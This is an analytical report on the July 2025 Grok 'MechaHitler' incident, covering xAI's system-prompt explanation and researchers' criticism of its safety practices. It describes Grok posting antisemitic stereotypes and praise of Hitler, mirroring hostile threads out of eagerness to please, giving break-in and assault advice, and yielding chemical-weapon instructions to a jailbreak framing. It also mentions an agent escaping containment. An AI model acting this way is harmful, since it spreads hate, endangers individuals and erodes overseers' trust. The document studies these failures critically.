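# Nathaniel Whittemore's coverage of the Grok "MechaHitler" incident and the criticism of xAI's safety practices

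## Who is Nathaniel Whittemore, and what was the Grok incident he covered?

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a daily podcast of AI news and analysis that began in 2023 as The AI Breakdown. A typical episode covers a few headlines, then spends the rest of its time on one main story. The notes to Whittemore's *The AI Daily Brief* list episodes of 26 to 31 minutes in May 2026, and his 18 July 2025 episode runs 23 minutes. He also hosts The Breakdown, a daily cryptocurrency podcast, and founded and runs Superintelligent, which taught people to use AI tools through video tutorials when Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024) profiled him. His audience seems to lean towards people who use AI at work. The consultancy KPMG and several sellers of business software sponsor The AI Daily Brief, and one reviewer on its Apple Podcasts page is a lawyer whose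 practice is mostly AI.

Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People can use it privately in an app or get a public reply by tagging @grok in a post on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025, the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies the same day, launched a stronger model the following night, and then apologised, blaming a stray set of instructions.

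### From 4 to 12 July 2025

Musk had been unhappy with Grok for weeks. In June, Grok's public account told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", but according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the answer was right. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Madison Czopek reviewed the replies in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) and found false claims among them, such as that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice.

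Two days later, xAI rewrote its published instructions for Grok. In *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, Alexander Saeedy (2025) traced the change through the public logs. In one new line, xAI told Grok that its responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the claims were well substantiated. In another, it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

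On Tuesday 8 July, Grok published the posts that made the news. In replies about an X account named Cindy Steinberg, it wrote that people with such surnames keep turning up in "anti-white" activism, and elsewhere it named Hitler as the man to deal with them. It called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and later described its use of the name as "pure satire". Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota with a large following on X, found that other users had got Grok to give them advice on how to break into his house and assault him.

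xAI disabled the Grok account's replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. It deleted some of the posts and announced through the account that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", a statement that Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that evening. That night, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from its published instructions. By the next morning, Turkey had blocked some access to Grok and Poland was planning to report xAI to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her departure that Wednesday without connecting it to Grok.

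Musk gave his first explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Late that night he presented Grok 4, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored at 73 on its index of model intelligence, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 70. According to Saeedy, Musk did not directly address the malfunction at the launch. xAI released the model without a system card, the report on training and safety tests that often accompanies a release. On the night of 11 to 12 July, xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior that many experienced" and published its account of the cause.

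### How a system prompt works

That explanation depends on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company puts at the start of the text a chatbot's language model reads, before anything the user has typed. The model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting what should come next in that text. For the public @grok account, the text would consist roughly of xAI's instructions, followed by the X thread in which someone has tagged the account, and then that user's request.

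Training, by contrast, adjusts the numbers inside the model, which takes time and a great deal of computing. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that editing the system prompt changes behaviour at once without altering those numbers. These quick changes are hard to control. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. An instruction shifts the odds of every sentence that follows, including sentences its author did not anticipate.

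### One thread, reply by reply

A troll account using the name Steinberg posted on X that children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas were "future fascists". Grok replied by linking the account to a woman in a video screenshot and called her a "radical leftist" who was celebrating the deaths of white children. The identification was probably false. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account appeared to have no connection to the woman in it. Grok then drew attention to the surname and added "every damn time", a stock phrase in antisemitic memes.

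According to xAI's later account, the model was then being given several instructions it should not have had. One told it to bring up any news or backstory related to the post. Others told it to match the post's tone, to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". The post was a furious one about dead children. A model following those instructions would produce a heated, personal reply in the style of posts on X, where the surname meme circulates.

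Users then asked what "every damn time" meant. Because Grok's remark was now part of the text it was continuing, the natural continuation was to explain it, and Grok did so with a string of stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right network Gab, shared the exchange approvingly. Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem". The question presupposed that there was a problem, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", using "every damn time" again. Asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and sending them to camps, in replies that Czopek quotes from the New York Times.

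This explanation is a reconstruction, because xAI published the instructions and described their general effect but did not release the complete text behind any single reply. Mirroring explains the later replies well, since each user pushed a little further and Grok went along. It explains the surname remark less well, because Grok seems to have made it before anyone asked, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Stancil's case involved a different failure, in which a user asked outright for break-in instructions and Grok did not refuse.

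### What xAI blamed

xAI's full statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces, puts the start at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. An update to what the company called an "upstream code path", meaning software that sits between X and the model, added a block of obsolete instructions to what the public account was reading. The block held eleven instructions. It stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI pulled the plug on the afternoon of 8 July.

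xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, which involve removing one piece of a system and rerunning it to see whether the fault goes away. It identified three instructions: to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect a post's tone and context, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. Together, xAI wrote, these led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to engage the user, and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, "including any hate speech". The company said it had deleted the block, simulated the threads that had gone wrong, and added extra monitoring and pre-release checks.

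It also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service running on a Grok model had been affected. If the second claim is right, it is decent evidence for the first, since the same model worked normally without the extra instructions.

Musk's "too compliant" remark is compatible with xAI's account, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread is in effect an instruction to comply with whoever set the tone. But Musk emphasized users who manipulate the bot, while xAI emphasized its own faulty update. Another of his posts is harder to reconcile with xAI's account. On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by editing Grok's instructions, and that the obstacle was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's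 antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had just said was not at fault. Musk was writing about the general difficulty of avoiding both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", rather than the 16 hours in particular, but the company's owner was still admitting that part of the problem was in the model.

The two positions are compatible, since the stray instructions could have triggered the posts while Grok was already susceptible to producing them. The instructions may well have been the trigger, but none of the eleven mentions Jews, Hitler or any ethnic group, so the content had to come from the threads or from the model's training. The programmer Ian Bicking made a stronger version of this argument in a comment that Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, added to his notes on Grok 4. Bicking argued that a tweak to the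 system prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism, and that if it can do so to Grok, xAI has a looser approach to safety. The comment, as Willison quotes it, doesn't include a test of the same instructions on a rival model. There is also a precedent for a chatbot praising Hitler, since Twitter users goaded Microsoft's Tay into it within a day of its release in 2016. But that was nine years before the Grok incident, and the burden of proof seems to me to be on xAI.

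### The February and May incidents, and Grok 4's surname

xAI had blamed Grok's instructions twice before that year. In February users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, put it down to a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. He said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had reverted the line once users pointed it out.

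For several hours on 14 May, Grok's public account answered questions about baseball salaries and streaming services with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt but did not name the person responsible. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company admitted someone had bypassed its code review. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

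This history supports xAI's explanation in one respect, since it shows that a few words in the prompt could change what Grok told thousands of people overnight. But the earlier instructions specified content. The February instruction named Musk and Trump, and the May one, by xAI's account, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The lines xAI blamed in July prescribed only a manner of responding, so the model itself was responsible for more of what Grok said.

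xAI's record is also evidence against its safeguards. The company described the July change as an ordinary update with an unintended effect, not an unauthorised one. The update reached Grok through surrounding code, so publishing the prompt file did not expose it. It also stayed active for 16 hours despite the monitoring xAI promised in May. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it left the account running until mid-afternoon.

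Days later, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler". xAI said, in a statement Willison reproduced on 15 July, that the model had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral jokes about the incident. Unlike the first time, obsolete instructions were not involved. xAI again edited the prompt, telling Grok 4 to distrust outside sources about its own identity. The same announcement dealt with a second fault, in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* pointed out that the new model's prompt again permitted "politically incorrect" statements if they were well supported.

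### What outsiders could check

Because xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts, outsiders could check part of xAI's account against a public repository. One of the eleven instructions, to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media, matches a line that xAI had published on 16 May. That fits the claim that old instructions had been reintroduced.

Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the most important line, the one about not being afraid to offend, and did not find it. Like many reporters, he had earlier suspected the lines published on 6 July, but he corrected himself when xAI blamed different ones. He also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, so no one could tell from it which prompt the account was using at a given moment.

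The role of the 6 July line is therefore unclear. It was in the published prompt throughout the 16 hours and encouraged the same kind of response as the line xAI blamed. xAI removed it that night but never mentioned it in its explanation. The ablation results might settle the question, but xAI published only the conclusion it drew from them.

Researchers could still test the prompts they had. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive published versions of its prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the outcome: by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, while those on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. The prompt could therefore shift Grok's politics, but only partly. The test did not reproduce the conditions of 8 July, which would have required the upstream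 code, the exact model version and the hostile threads, some of which survive only in screenshots.

Grok's own explanation of the posts is not reliable evidence, because a chatbot asked about its faults produces a plausible answer without access to the company's logs. On the evening of 8 July, the public account described its posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration", but xAI reached a different conclusion four days later. xAI disclosed even less about Grok's training. Saeedy noted that the company does not publish the metrics its engineers use to teach Grok what counts as a good answer, and without them nobody outside xAI could tell how much provocation it took to produce such posts.

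## What did Whittemore say about the incident, and how much did he think it mattered?

Whittemore's published episode notes do not give his opinion of the MechaHitler posts. He released eleven episodes between 8 and 18 July 2025, but only the notes for an episode on the launch of Grok 4 mention Grok or xAI. Those notes do not mention the posts, the changes to Grok's system prompt or the criticism of xAI's safety practices by researchers at rival laboratories. The notes are only a few sentences long, so he may have discussed all three on air. His opinions of xAI are easier to find on commercial questions, especially in an April 2025 episode about its merger with X. His most general statement about learning from AI failures, in August 2026, concerned OpenAI.

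### The July episodes

Whittemore's Grok 4 episode, *Is Grok 4 the Best LLM Yet?*, is dated 11 July, two days after the launch and just before xAI's apology. According to its notes, he covers the "bombastic midnight launch event", the performance claims, and why "even Grok skeptics" were starting to take the model seriously. The claims included a top score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The notes end with a question about whether the model was as good as Musk said: is Grok 4 state of the art or "just another Musk-fueled hype cycle"? It is unclear from the notes what the sceptics had doubted, which could have been the benchmark scores, Musk's promises or the conduct of the public @grok account.

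The AI Daily Brief had other main stories in the days around the incident. The 8 July episode was about a warning from Ford's chief executive that AI could eliminate half of US white-collar jobs, and the next two covered types of AI agent and the expected release of GPT-5. After Grok 4, the show covered AI web browsers, Whittemore's own uses of AI, Google's $2.4 billion deal for the technology and top staff of the coding startup Windsurf, and two studies of AI at work. Both episodes dated 18 July were about new tools.

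These are only the main stories, because most of the July notes omit the short headlines that usually open an episode. Those headlines can include safety news. In the notes to his 1 September 2026 episode, Whittemore lists an "unguardrailed cyber model" and changes to Anthropic's alignment practices among them. The notes can also be wrong, as on 16 July 2025, when they described METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as belonging to Meta. They show fairly well what an episode was about, but they are a poor guide to Whittemore's opinions.

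Another publication, the newsletter *Worth Knowing* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called Grok's behaviour on X "the biggest drag" on the release of Grok 4. Its 17 July report also said that users found the model unintuitive and a bit "overcooked". It reported high benchmark scores, which it attributed largely to computing power, including a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors in Memphis.

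xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, so a business customer had little to go on except the company's recent conduct, and the public Grok account was the most visible part of that. A customer might still argue that the incident had no bearing on Grok 4 as a business product. According to xAI, the stray instructions had reached only the public account, and a company buying access to Grok 4 would write its own instructions. A safety report would have made that argument stronger.

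### How he separates other people's opinions from his own

The AI Daily Brief's *Grok's xAI Acquires X.com*, which has a full transcript, was released on 1 April 2025, three months before the incident. Its main story was the all-stock deal in which Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network, X. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion, about double its value the previous December, and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt.

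Whittemore told listeners that opinions on the deal "basically come down to what you think of Elon Musk", and read out several. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it a smart move, because X would supply training data while other AI companies were fighting copyright lawsuits. A commentator posting as Compound248 thought it looked desperate, since xAI had almost no revenue and was losing cash. Adam Cochran accused Musk of shortchanging investors in both companies and selling users' data to himself. Whittemore described Compound248's view as fairly middle of the road and Cochran's as more antagonistic, but adopted neither.

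He stated his own view more explicitly on another story in the same episode. After reading a Bloomberg columnist's argument that the AI industry was burning through unprecedented amounts of cash, Whittemore said he remained sceptical of that type of analysis but thought it worth noting because the opinion was common. He also said that the slowest part of making his podcasts is going through dozens or even hundreds of opinions on a story. So if he reads out a researcher's attack on xAI in a recording from July, that alone would not show that he agreed with it. The sentences before and after it would be more useful evidence, because that is where he tends to mark his own view with "I think".

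### xAI as a competitor

Whittemore viewed the merger favourably, with some reservations. He joked that Musk is "a great dealmaker when he's negotiating with himself", and said he was not commenting on self-dealing or the valuations. Setting those issues aside, he thought the logic of the deal was clear, since the companies already shared data, users and some staff.

He argued that people who saw the deal as a way to get training data might be underestimating the value of connecting Grok to live posts on X. AI companies were competing to be the place where people begin a search. He said Grok could draw on both the news and what people were saying about it, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could not match. He admitted that he had a particular point of view, because both of his podcasts focus on the discussion around events.

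The argument holds for research, where a stream of angry or false posts is useful evidence of how people are reacting. The public @grok account, however, also replied in the threads it read. In July, xAI's stray instructions told it to match a thread's tone, so the posts became examples to imitate. Grok 4's surname problem showed that research has a weakness too, since the model searched the web for facts about itself and came back with a joke. Whittemore was discussing search in April, and the transcript contains nothing about the risks of letting a chatbot reply in public.

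The episode also does not discuss whether Grok was safe. It comes closest in a passage on Google's Gemini 2.5, where Whittemore reads out VentureBeat's view that visible reasoning lets business users check how a model reached its answer. Whittemore himself concluded that the leading laboratories would compete less on general performance and more on particular uses, with customers choosing whatever worked best for each job. By that standard, the July incident would matter a great deal to a company that wanted Grok to answer its customers in public, and much less to one that wanted help with code.

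His later episodes on xAI also have business as their main story. In early February 2026, The AI Daily Brief covered the company's merger with SpaceX and Musk's plans for data centres in orbit. According to the notes for the 17 June episode, *A Big Shift in the AI Race*, Whittemore saw SpaceX turning its stock-market listing into an advantage in AI, with the coding company Cursor as part of Musk's strategy. In an August episode on Grok 4.6, he quoted Musk's promise that Grok 4.7 would be significantly better. He also quoted the journalist Deirdre Bosa, who put xAI on a "credible list" of laboratories alongside Chinese and open-weight developers. Her remark suggests that, in at least one business journalist's view, the incident did not keep xAI out of the top group of laboratories for long.

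### Observed problems and imagined futures

On 27 August 2026 Whittemore released *How We Deal With Rogue AI*, about an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped containment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the notes, Whittemore examined why oversight had failed and argued that effective safeguards "must evolve from observed problems rather than imagined futures". They describe the incident as the clearest look yet at how the industry responds when a theoretical risk becomes real.

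He took a similar line on Moltbook in February 2026, starting in both cases from what the systems had done. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and more than 1.5 million of them joined within a week. According to the notes in The AI Daily Brief, debates about consciousness and AI takeover miss the real story, and Moltbook matters even if the agents have no intentions or inner life, because it shows how large numbers of them interact and what security risks follow.

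Neither set of notes applies this approach to Grok, and it could support more than one conclusion about the July incident. Fixing observed problems is roughly what xAI did in February, May and July 2025, but each new failure had a different cause from the last. A defender of the approach could answer that xAI learned too little from each case, since effective monitoring of the kind it promised in May should have caught the July posts much sooner.

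The principle is harder to apply to the researchers' complaint that xAI had published no safety testing for Grok 4. Some safety tests concern harms that have not happened yet, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon, and in that sense they start from an imagined future. But tests run before release also produce observations, before anyone gets hurt. It is not clear from the notes whether Whittemore would count such results as observed problems.

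### A warning shot

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, gave the incident much more weight. It made a video about the incident for AI in Context, a YouTube channel about transformative AI and its risks, hosted by Aric Floyd. The video treats the posts as a warning shot, meaning a failure that does limited damage but reveals a danger that could later do much more. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the forum post introducing the video, describes Grok "suddenly" changing from a fairly neutral commentator into a Nazi-minded troll.

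The best evidence for this reading is that xAI was slow to stop the posts and launched a more capable model the next night without publishing a safety report. If a company works like this when the worst result is vile posts, there is reason to worry about how it will work when its models can do more damage. The case is stronger than "suddenly" suggests, because the February and May incidents had already shown how easily Grok's instructions could go wrong.

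On the other hand, the failure was easy to notice and stop. Thousands of people could see the posts, and xAI ended them by switching off the account's replies. The disasters that most worry AI safety researchers involve systems that hide what they are doing or that people cannot shut down, and neither happened here. Microsoft's Tay behaved similarly with far cruder technology, so the behaviour is not a sign of growing capability. The incident is therefore much better evidence about xAI's habits than about what advanced AI systems will do on their own.

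### Krugman's argument

The economist Paul Krugman argued that the incident came from pushing a model away from informed opinion. Such a claim would rest on roughly the following reasoning. A language model trained on a wide range of text will often repeat what well-informed sources say. An owner who dislikes those answers can train or instruct it to treat those sources as unreliable. But writers who reject mainstream authority on one subject often reject it on others, and some of what they write is conspiracy theory and antisemitism. An owner who only wants a less liberal model may therefore get one that repeats that material too.

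Some of the best evidence for this comes from Musk, who objected to a correct answer about political violence and then asked X users for "politically incorrect" training material. He later complained that it was hard to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", which is close to admitting that moving Grok away from one had brought it nearer to the other.

The timing counts against that explanation, because xAI had published the line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims the day before the trouble began. The instruction to distrust mainstream authority and media was not among the three instructions xAI blamed. In the New York Times test, the published prompts moved Grok's politics only part of the way to the right, which is far short of praising Hitler, so steering a model's politics does not seem to be enough by itself to cause such behavior.

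Krugman's argument explains where the content came from better than it explains why it appeared on 8 July. The instructions xAI blamed contained no antisemitism, but if training had already moved the model towards antisemitic material, they would have needed to change its behaviour much less to produce those replies. To check this, an outsider would need to give the same eleven instructions and the same threads to a version of Grok from before Musk's attempts to change its politics, and compare the replies.

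## What did researchers at other laboratories object to, and were they right?

Researchers at rival laboratories who criticised xAI in mid-July 2025 wrote mainly about Grok 4, which the company launched the night after the MechaHitler posts. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic correctly objected that xAI had released one of the most capable models of its time without publishing any safety tests. Marks also seemed to say that xAI had done no testing at all, which an adviser to the company denied. A published report would probably not have prevented the posts, because xAI traced them to instructions that reached the public @grok account after training.

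### What a system card contains

A system card, which xAI calls a model card, describes a model's training, safety tests and safeguards. Leading laboratories typically publish one with each frontier model, as Nolan (2025) explained in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Many cards include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could substantially help someone cause grave harm, such as by making a biological weapon.

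xAI eventually published a *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, which describes how the company tested the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. xAI first removed the safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the model's scores. It then gave Grok 4 written questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. Grok 4 scored 60% through the API, the service for outside developers, and 71% in xAI's consumer apps, while human experts score 22.1%. Grok 4 also beat the experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols, by a smaller margin.

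xAI also tested whether Grok 4, with its safeguards on, would share that knowledge. The company wrote thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and the model answered almost none of them. It answered no more than 1% when xAI added jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards worked less well on tasks that Grok 4 could carry out itself with software tools, where it complied with 14% of malicious requests.

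Results like these show outsiders that Grok 4 knows a great deal about virology, and that its safety therefore depends heavily on refusals and filters. Outsiders can also see what xAI left out, such as tests of nuclear or radiological knowledge. The results don't show whether a novice could actually make a weapon with Grok 4, and xAI cautions that a high score does not necessarily mean more risk. The company also chose the tests and ran most of them.

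### What Barak and Marks said

None of this was public in July. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote on X that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the thread at length in *AI #125*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Barak called "mechahitler" the smallest problem. He was more concerned that xAI had published no system card and no dangerous-capability results, and he said it was unclear whether Grok 4 had received any safety training. He also objected to how readily Grok 4 gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and to the AI companions xAI had released that week.

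Barak argued more broadly that everyday and catastrophic safety problems, which people often treat separately, both require a company to test its models, publish the results, research fixes and monitor what happens after release. He thought a company that skips this work while the stakes are low will be badly prepared when they are higher. On that view, the missing report and the Hitler posts are symptoms of the same problem, even though they involved different models.

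Marks called the launch "reckless" and a break with the best practices of other major laboratories. According to Nolan, Marks wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results warranted extra safeguards. He also noted that users had discovered only after the launch that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions.

xAI had made promises about this too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other companies in committing to be open about its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. In February 2025 it published a draft risk framework and said an update would follow within three months, but five months later it had not released one. So the critics were asking xAI to do roughly what it had already said it would do.

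### Weapons advice and AI companions

The best public evidence for Barak's claim about chemical weapons came from an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong, who asked Grok 4 how to make one "for educational purposes". By the user's account, the model identified the request as dangerous and illegal, researched it anyway, and produced several pages of instructions. The user reported similar results for suicide methods and extremist propaganda. Mowshowitz, who relays these tests, says xAI later added a few very basic guardrails. Because the user sensibly withheld the full instructions, other people could not judge whether they would have worked.

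Microsoft offers Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, and its own tests support the same conclusion. Its product page, *Grok 4*, describes the model as "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly through Azure, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on resisting jailbreaks. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, but it was also trying to sell Grok 4, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

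xAI's August card gives the complaint some support as well. According to the company, Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt. That suggests training alone had left the model fairly willing to help. The near-zero rates in the card are for the versions customers were using in August, so they don't show that Barak was wrong about the version he saw in July.

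The companions were animated characters for paying subscribers. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes the first two as Ani, a possessive anime girlfriend, and Bad Rudy, a crass red panda. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a LessWrong post, reproduces instructions that tell Ani she is in a "codepedent" [sic] relationship with the user, is extremely jealous, and should initiate explicit conversation most of the time. Barak said the feature tried to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependency on chatbots.

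This complaint differs from the others because the companions were working as intended. More testing might have measured how attached people became, but xAI had asked for that attachment in its written instructions. Barak offered no data on harm to users, and he could hardly have had any within days of the launch. If the instructions are genuine, though, he described the design accurately.

### The critics' own companies

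Barak and Marks both worked for companies that compete with xAI. Barak acknowledged this, writing that he had hesitated to post for that reason and did not want Grok to fail. Anyone could check whether a system card existed, even if competition might explain why the two researchers chose to criticise xAI. Willison, who works for neither company, had also noted that Grok 4 came without one. xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether it had a card or planned to release one.

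A better objection is that OpenAI and Google had also released models before their system cards. Marks conceded that both companies "have issues", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document what they found. The difference looks smaller in hindsight, since xAI later published a card too. But in July nobody outside the company knew that one was coming, and xAI had not published a card for any earlier Grok.

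The critics' employers had safety shortcomings too. Nolan cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025, which credited OpenAI and Anthropic with becoming more transparent but found that no major company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI. Being better than xAI at publishing reports is a fairly low standard, and Mowshowitz thought Barak was "entirely too generous" to the rest of the industry.

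Some people who worry about AI risk doubt that these reports are worth much, because a company can choose easy tests and a bad result rarely obliges it to stop. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is a reason to want better reports. Outsiders can criticise a weak test once a company publishes it, which they couldn't do with Grok 4 in July.

### Did xAI test Grok 4 before release?

Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied on X that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. His statement contradicts Marks if Marks meant that xAI had done no testing. Marks's wording is ambiguous, though. He said that other companies test their models *and* document the findings and that xAI does not, which could mean only that xAI does not document its tests. Barak had said only that xAI had published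 no information, which Hendrycks did not dispute.

Hendrycks was in a position to know, and the August card does contain evaluations of the kind he described. But those evaluations are undated, so they don't show what xAI knew on launch night. A card published at launch would have shown this. If the company had already seen Grok 4 outscore virologists, it appears to have launched the model with very little protection against misuse. If it ran those tests later, Marks was closer to the truth than Hendrycks's reply suggests.

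Unpublished tests don't answer the complaint about disclosure, because a company can truthfully say it tested a model whether the results were reassuring or alarming. Besides the results, outsiders need to know whether the testers removed the safeguards, how hard they pushed the model and what the company changed afterwards. Marks had asked whether the results would call for additional safeguards. xAI answered yes in August, saying it had put filters against bioweapons-related requests on all its products because of Grok 4's strength in biology.

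### Would a system card have prevented the July posts?

A system card would probably not have revealed the problem behind the "MechaHitler" posts. The public @grok account published them the day before Grok 4 launched, when the account was running on an earlier model. Even a thorough card for that earlier model would have described its behaviour under the instructions xAI used in the tests, not the stray instructions that xAI later blamed for the posts.

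The August card would not have helped much even if xAI had published it for the right model. It covers the consumer apps and the API but not the @grok account, and it includes no test for hate speech and no mention of the July posts. In one experiment, xAI put hostile text into the system prompt, which somewhat resembles what went wrong, but only to test whether the model would then help with crimes. Another experiment measures how far Grok's accuracy falls when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, such as what the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is. The users who led Grok towards Hitler also gave it a false premise, though a much more hateful one.

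Later tests had a similar gap. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, published in November 2025, reports how often the model refused a reused set of single requests that break the company's safety policy. In July, users had drawn Grok further over several replies, which a test that stops after one reply would miss.

To catch the July fault, xAI needed to control changes to a live product. Before an update reached the public account, engineers could have assembled the complete prompt and tested the model with it on hostile threads. They could then have tried the update on a small share of replies and quickly switched it off when the replies became offensive. These are ordinary precautions in software, and xAI said after the incident that it had added more checks before release.

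Testing a model and controlling the product are still connected, because in the August card xAI calls explicit instructions in the system prompt its "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and political bias. A careless edit to the prompt could therefore remove a protection that the published results depend on, and xAI had mishandled Grok's instructions six weeks earlier. A reader of the card could at least have spotted this weakness and asked how the company controls changes to the prompt.

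Sarah Constantin, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, gave two possible explanations for the posts. Perhaps xAI was careless, and boycotts and bad publicity might be enough to improve its behaviour. Or perhaps nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never do such things, which would be a reason to keep AI out of work where mistakes are costly. Mowshowitz thought both were true, but he didn't consider preventing hateful posts an especially hard case of the general problem. The instructions also stayed live for 16 hours, which suggests mostly carelessness.

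### What xAI published later

xAI released a new risk framework along with the Grok 4 card in August 2025. For the danger that people lose control of a model, it set one numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. The test puts a model in a situation where lying would be useful, asks separately what it believes, and counts how often it contradicts itself. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, so it passed.

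An AI safety blogger attacked the limit within weeks in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended. The criticism seems fair, since a model that lies when a scenario pushes it to is not necessarily scheming, and a model with dangerous aims might answer honestly on the test. It is also more useful than any criticism possible in July, because xAI had now published a limit and a score to argue about.

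xAI published reports on later models. Its April *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hacking and harmful manipulation. In July 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, renamed itself SpaceXAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. Five days later the company revised the card to correct several results, including those on self-harm and MASK.

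So the delay that Barak and Marks complained about had disappeared, at least for that model, but safety was not the main focus of the reports. SpaceXAI says in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that the document's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do and where it is most useful, which makes it partly a guide for customers. When the company launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September, it promised its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), an announcement mostly about coding and office work. Grok 4.8 was still in training in November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

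### The January 2026 image scandal

In a framework dated 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) presented Grok's availability on X as part of its safety work. It said that monitoring how the public used the chatbot and responding rapidly to risks helped it identify and reduce them. This argument has some merit because millions of users will try things no tester thinks of, but it also means that the public encounters failures first.

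Within days Grok was at the centre of another scandal. By early January, users were making nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive images or for edits that made clothed people appear undressed. Several governments opened investigations and others banned the service, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. xAI had by then been publishing model cards for more than four months, and its card for Grok 4.1 described filters against child sexual abuse material. As in July, the trouble came from a product that let people generate harmful material and post it publicly straight away.

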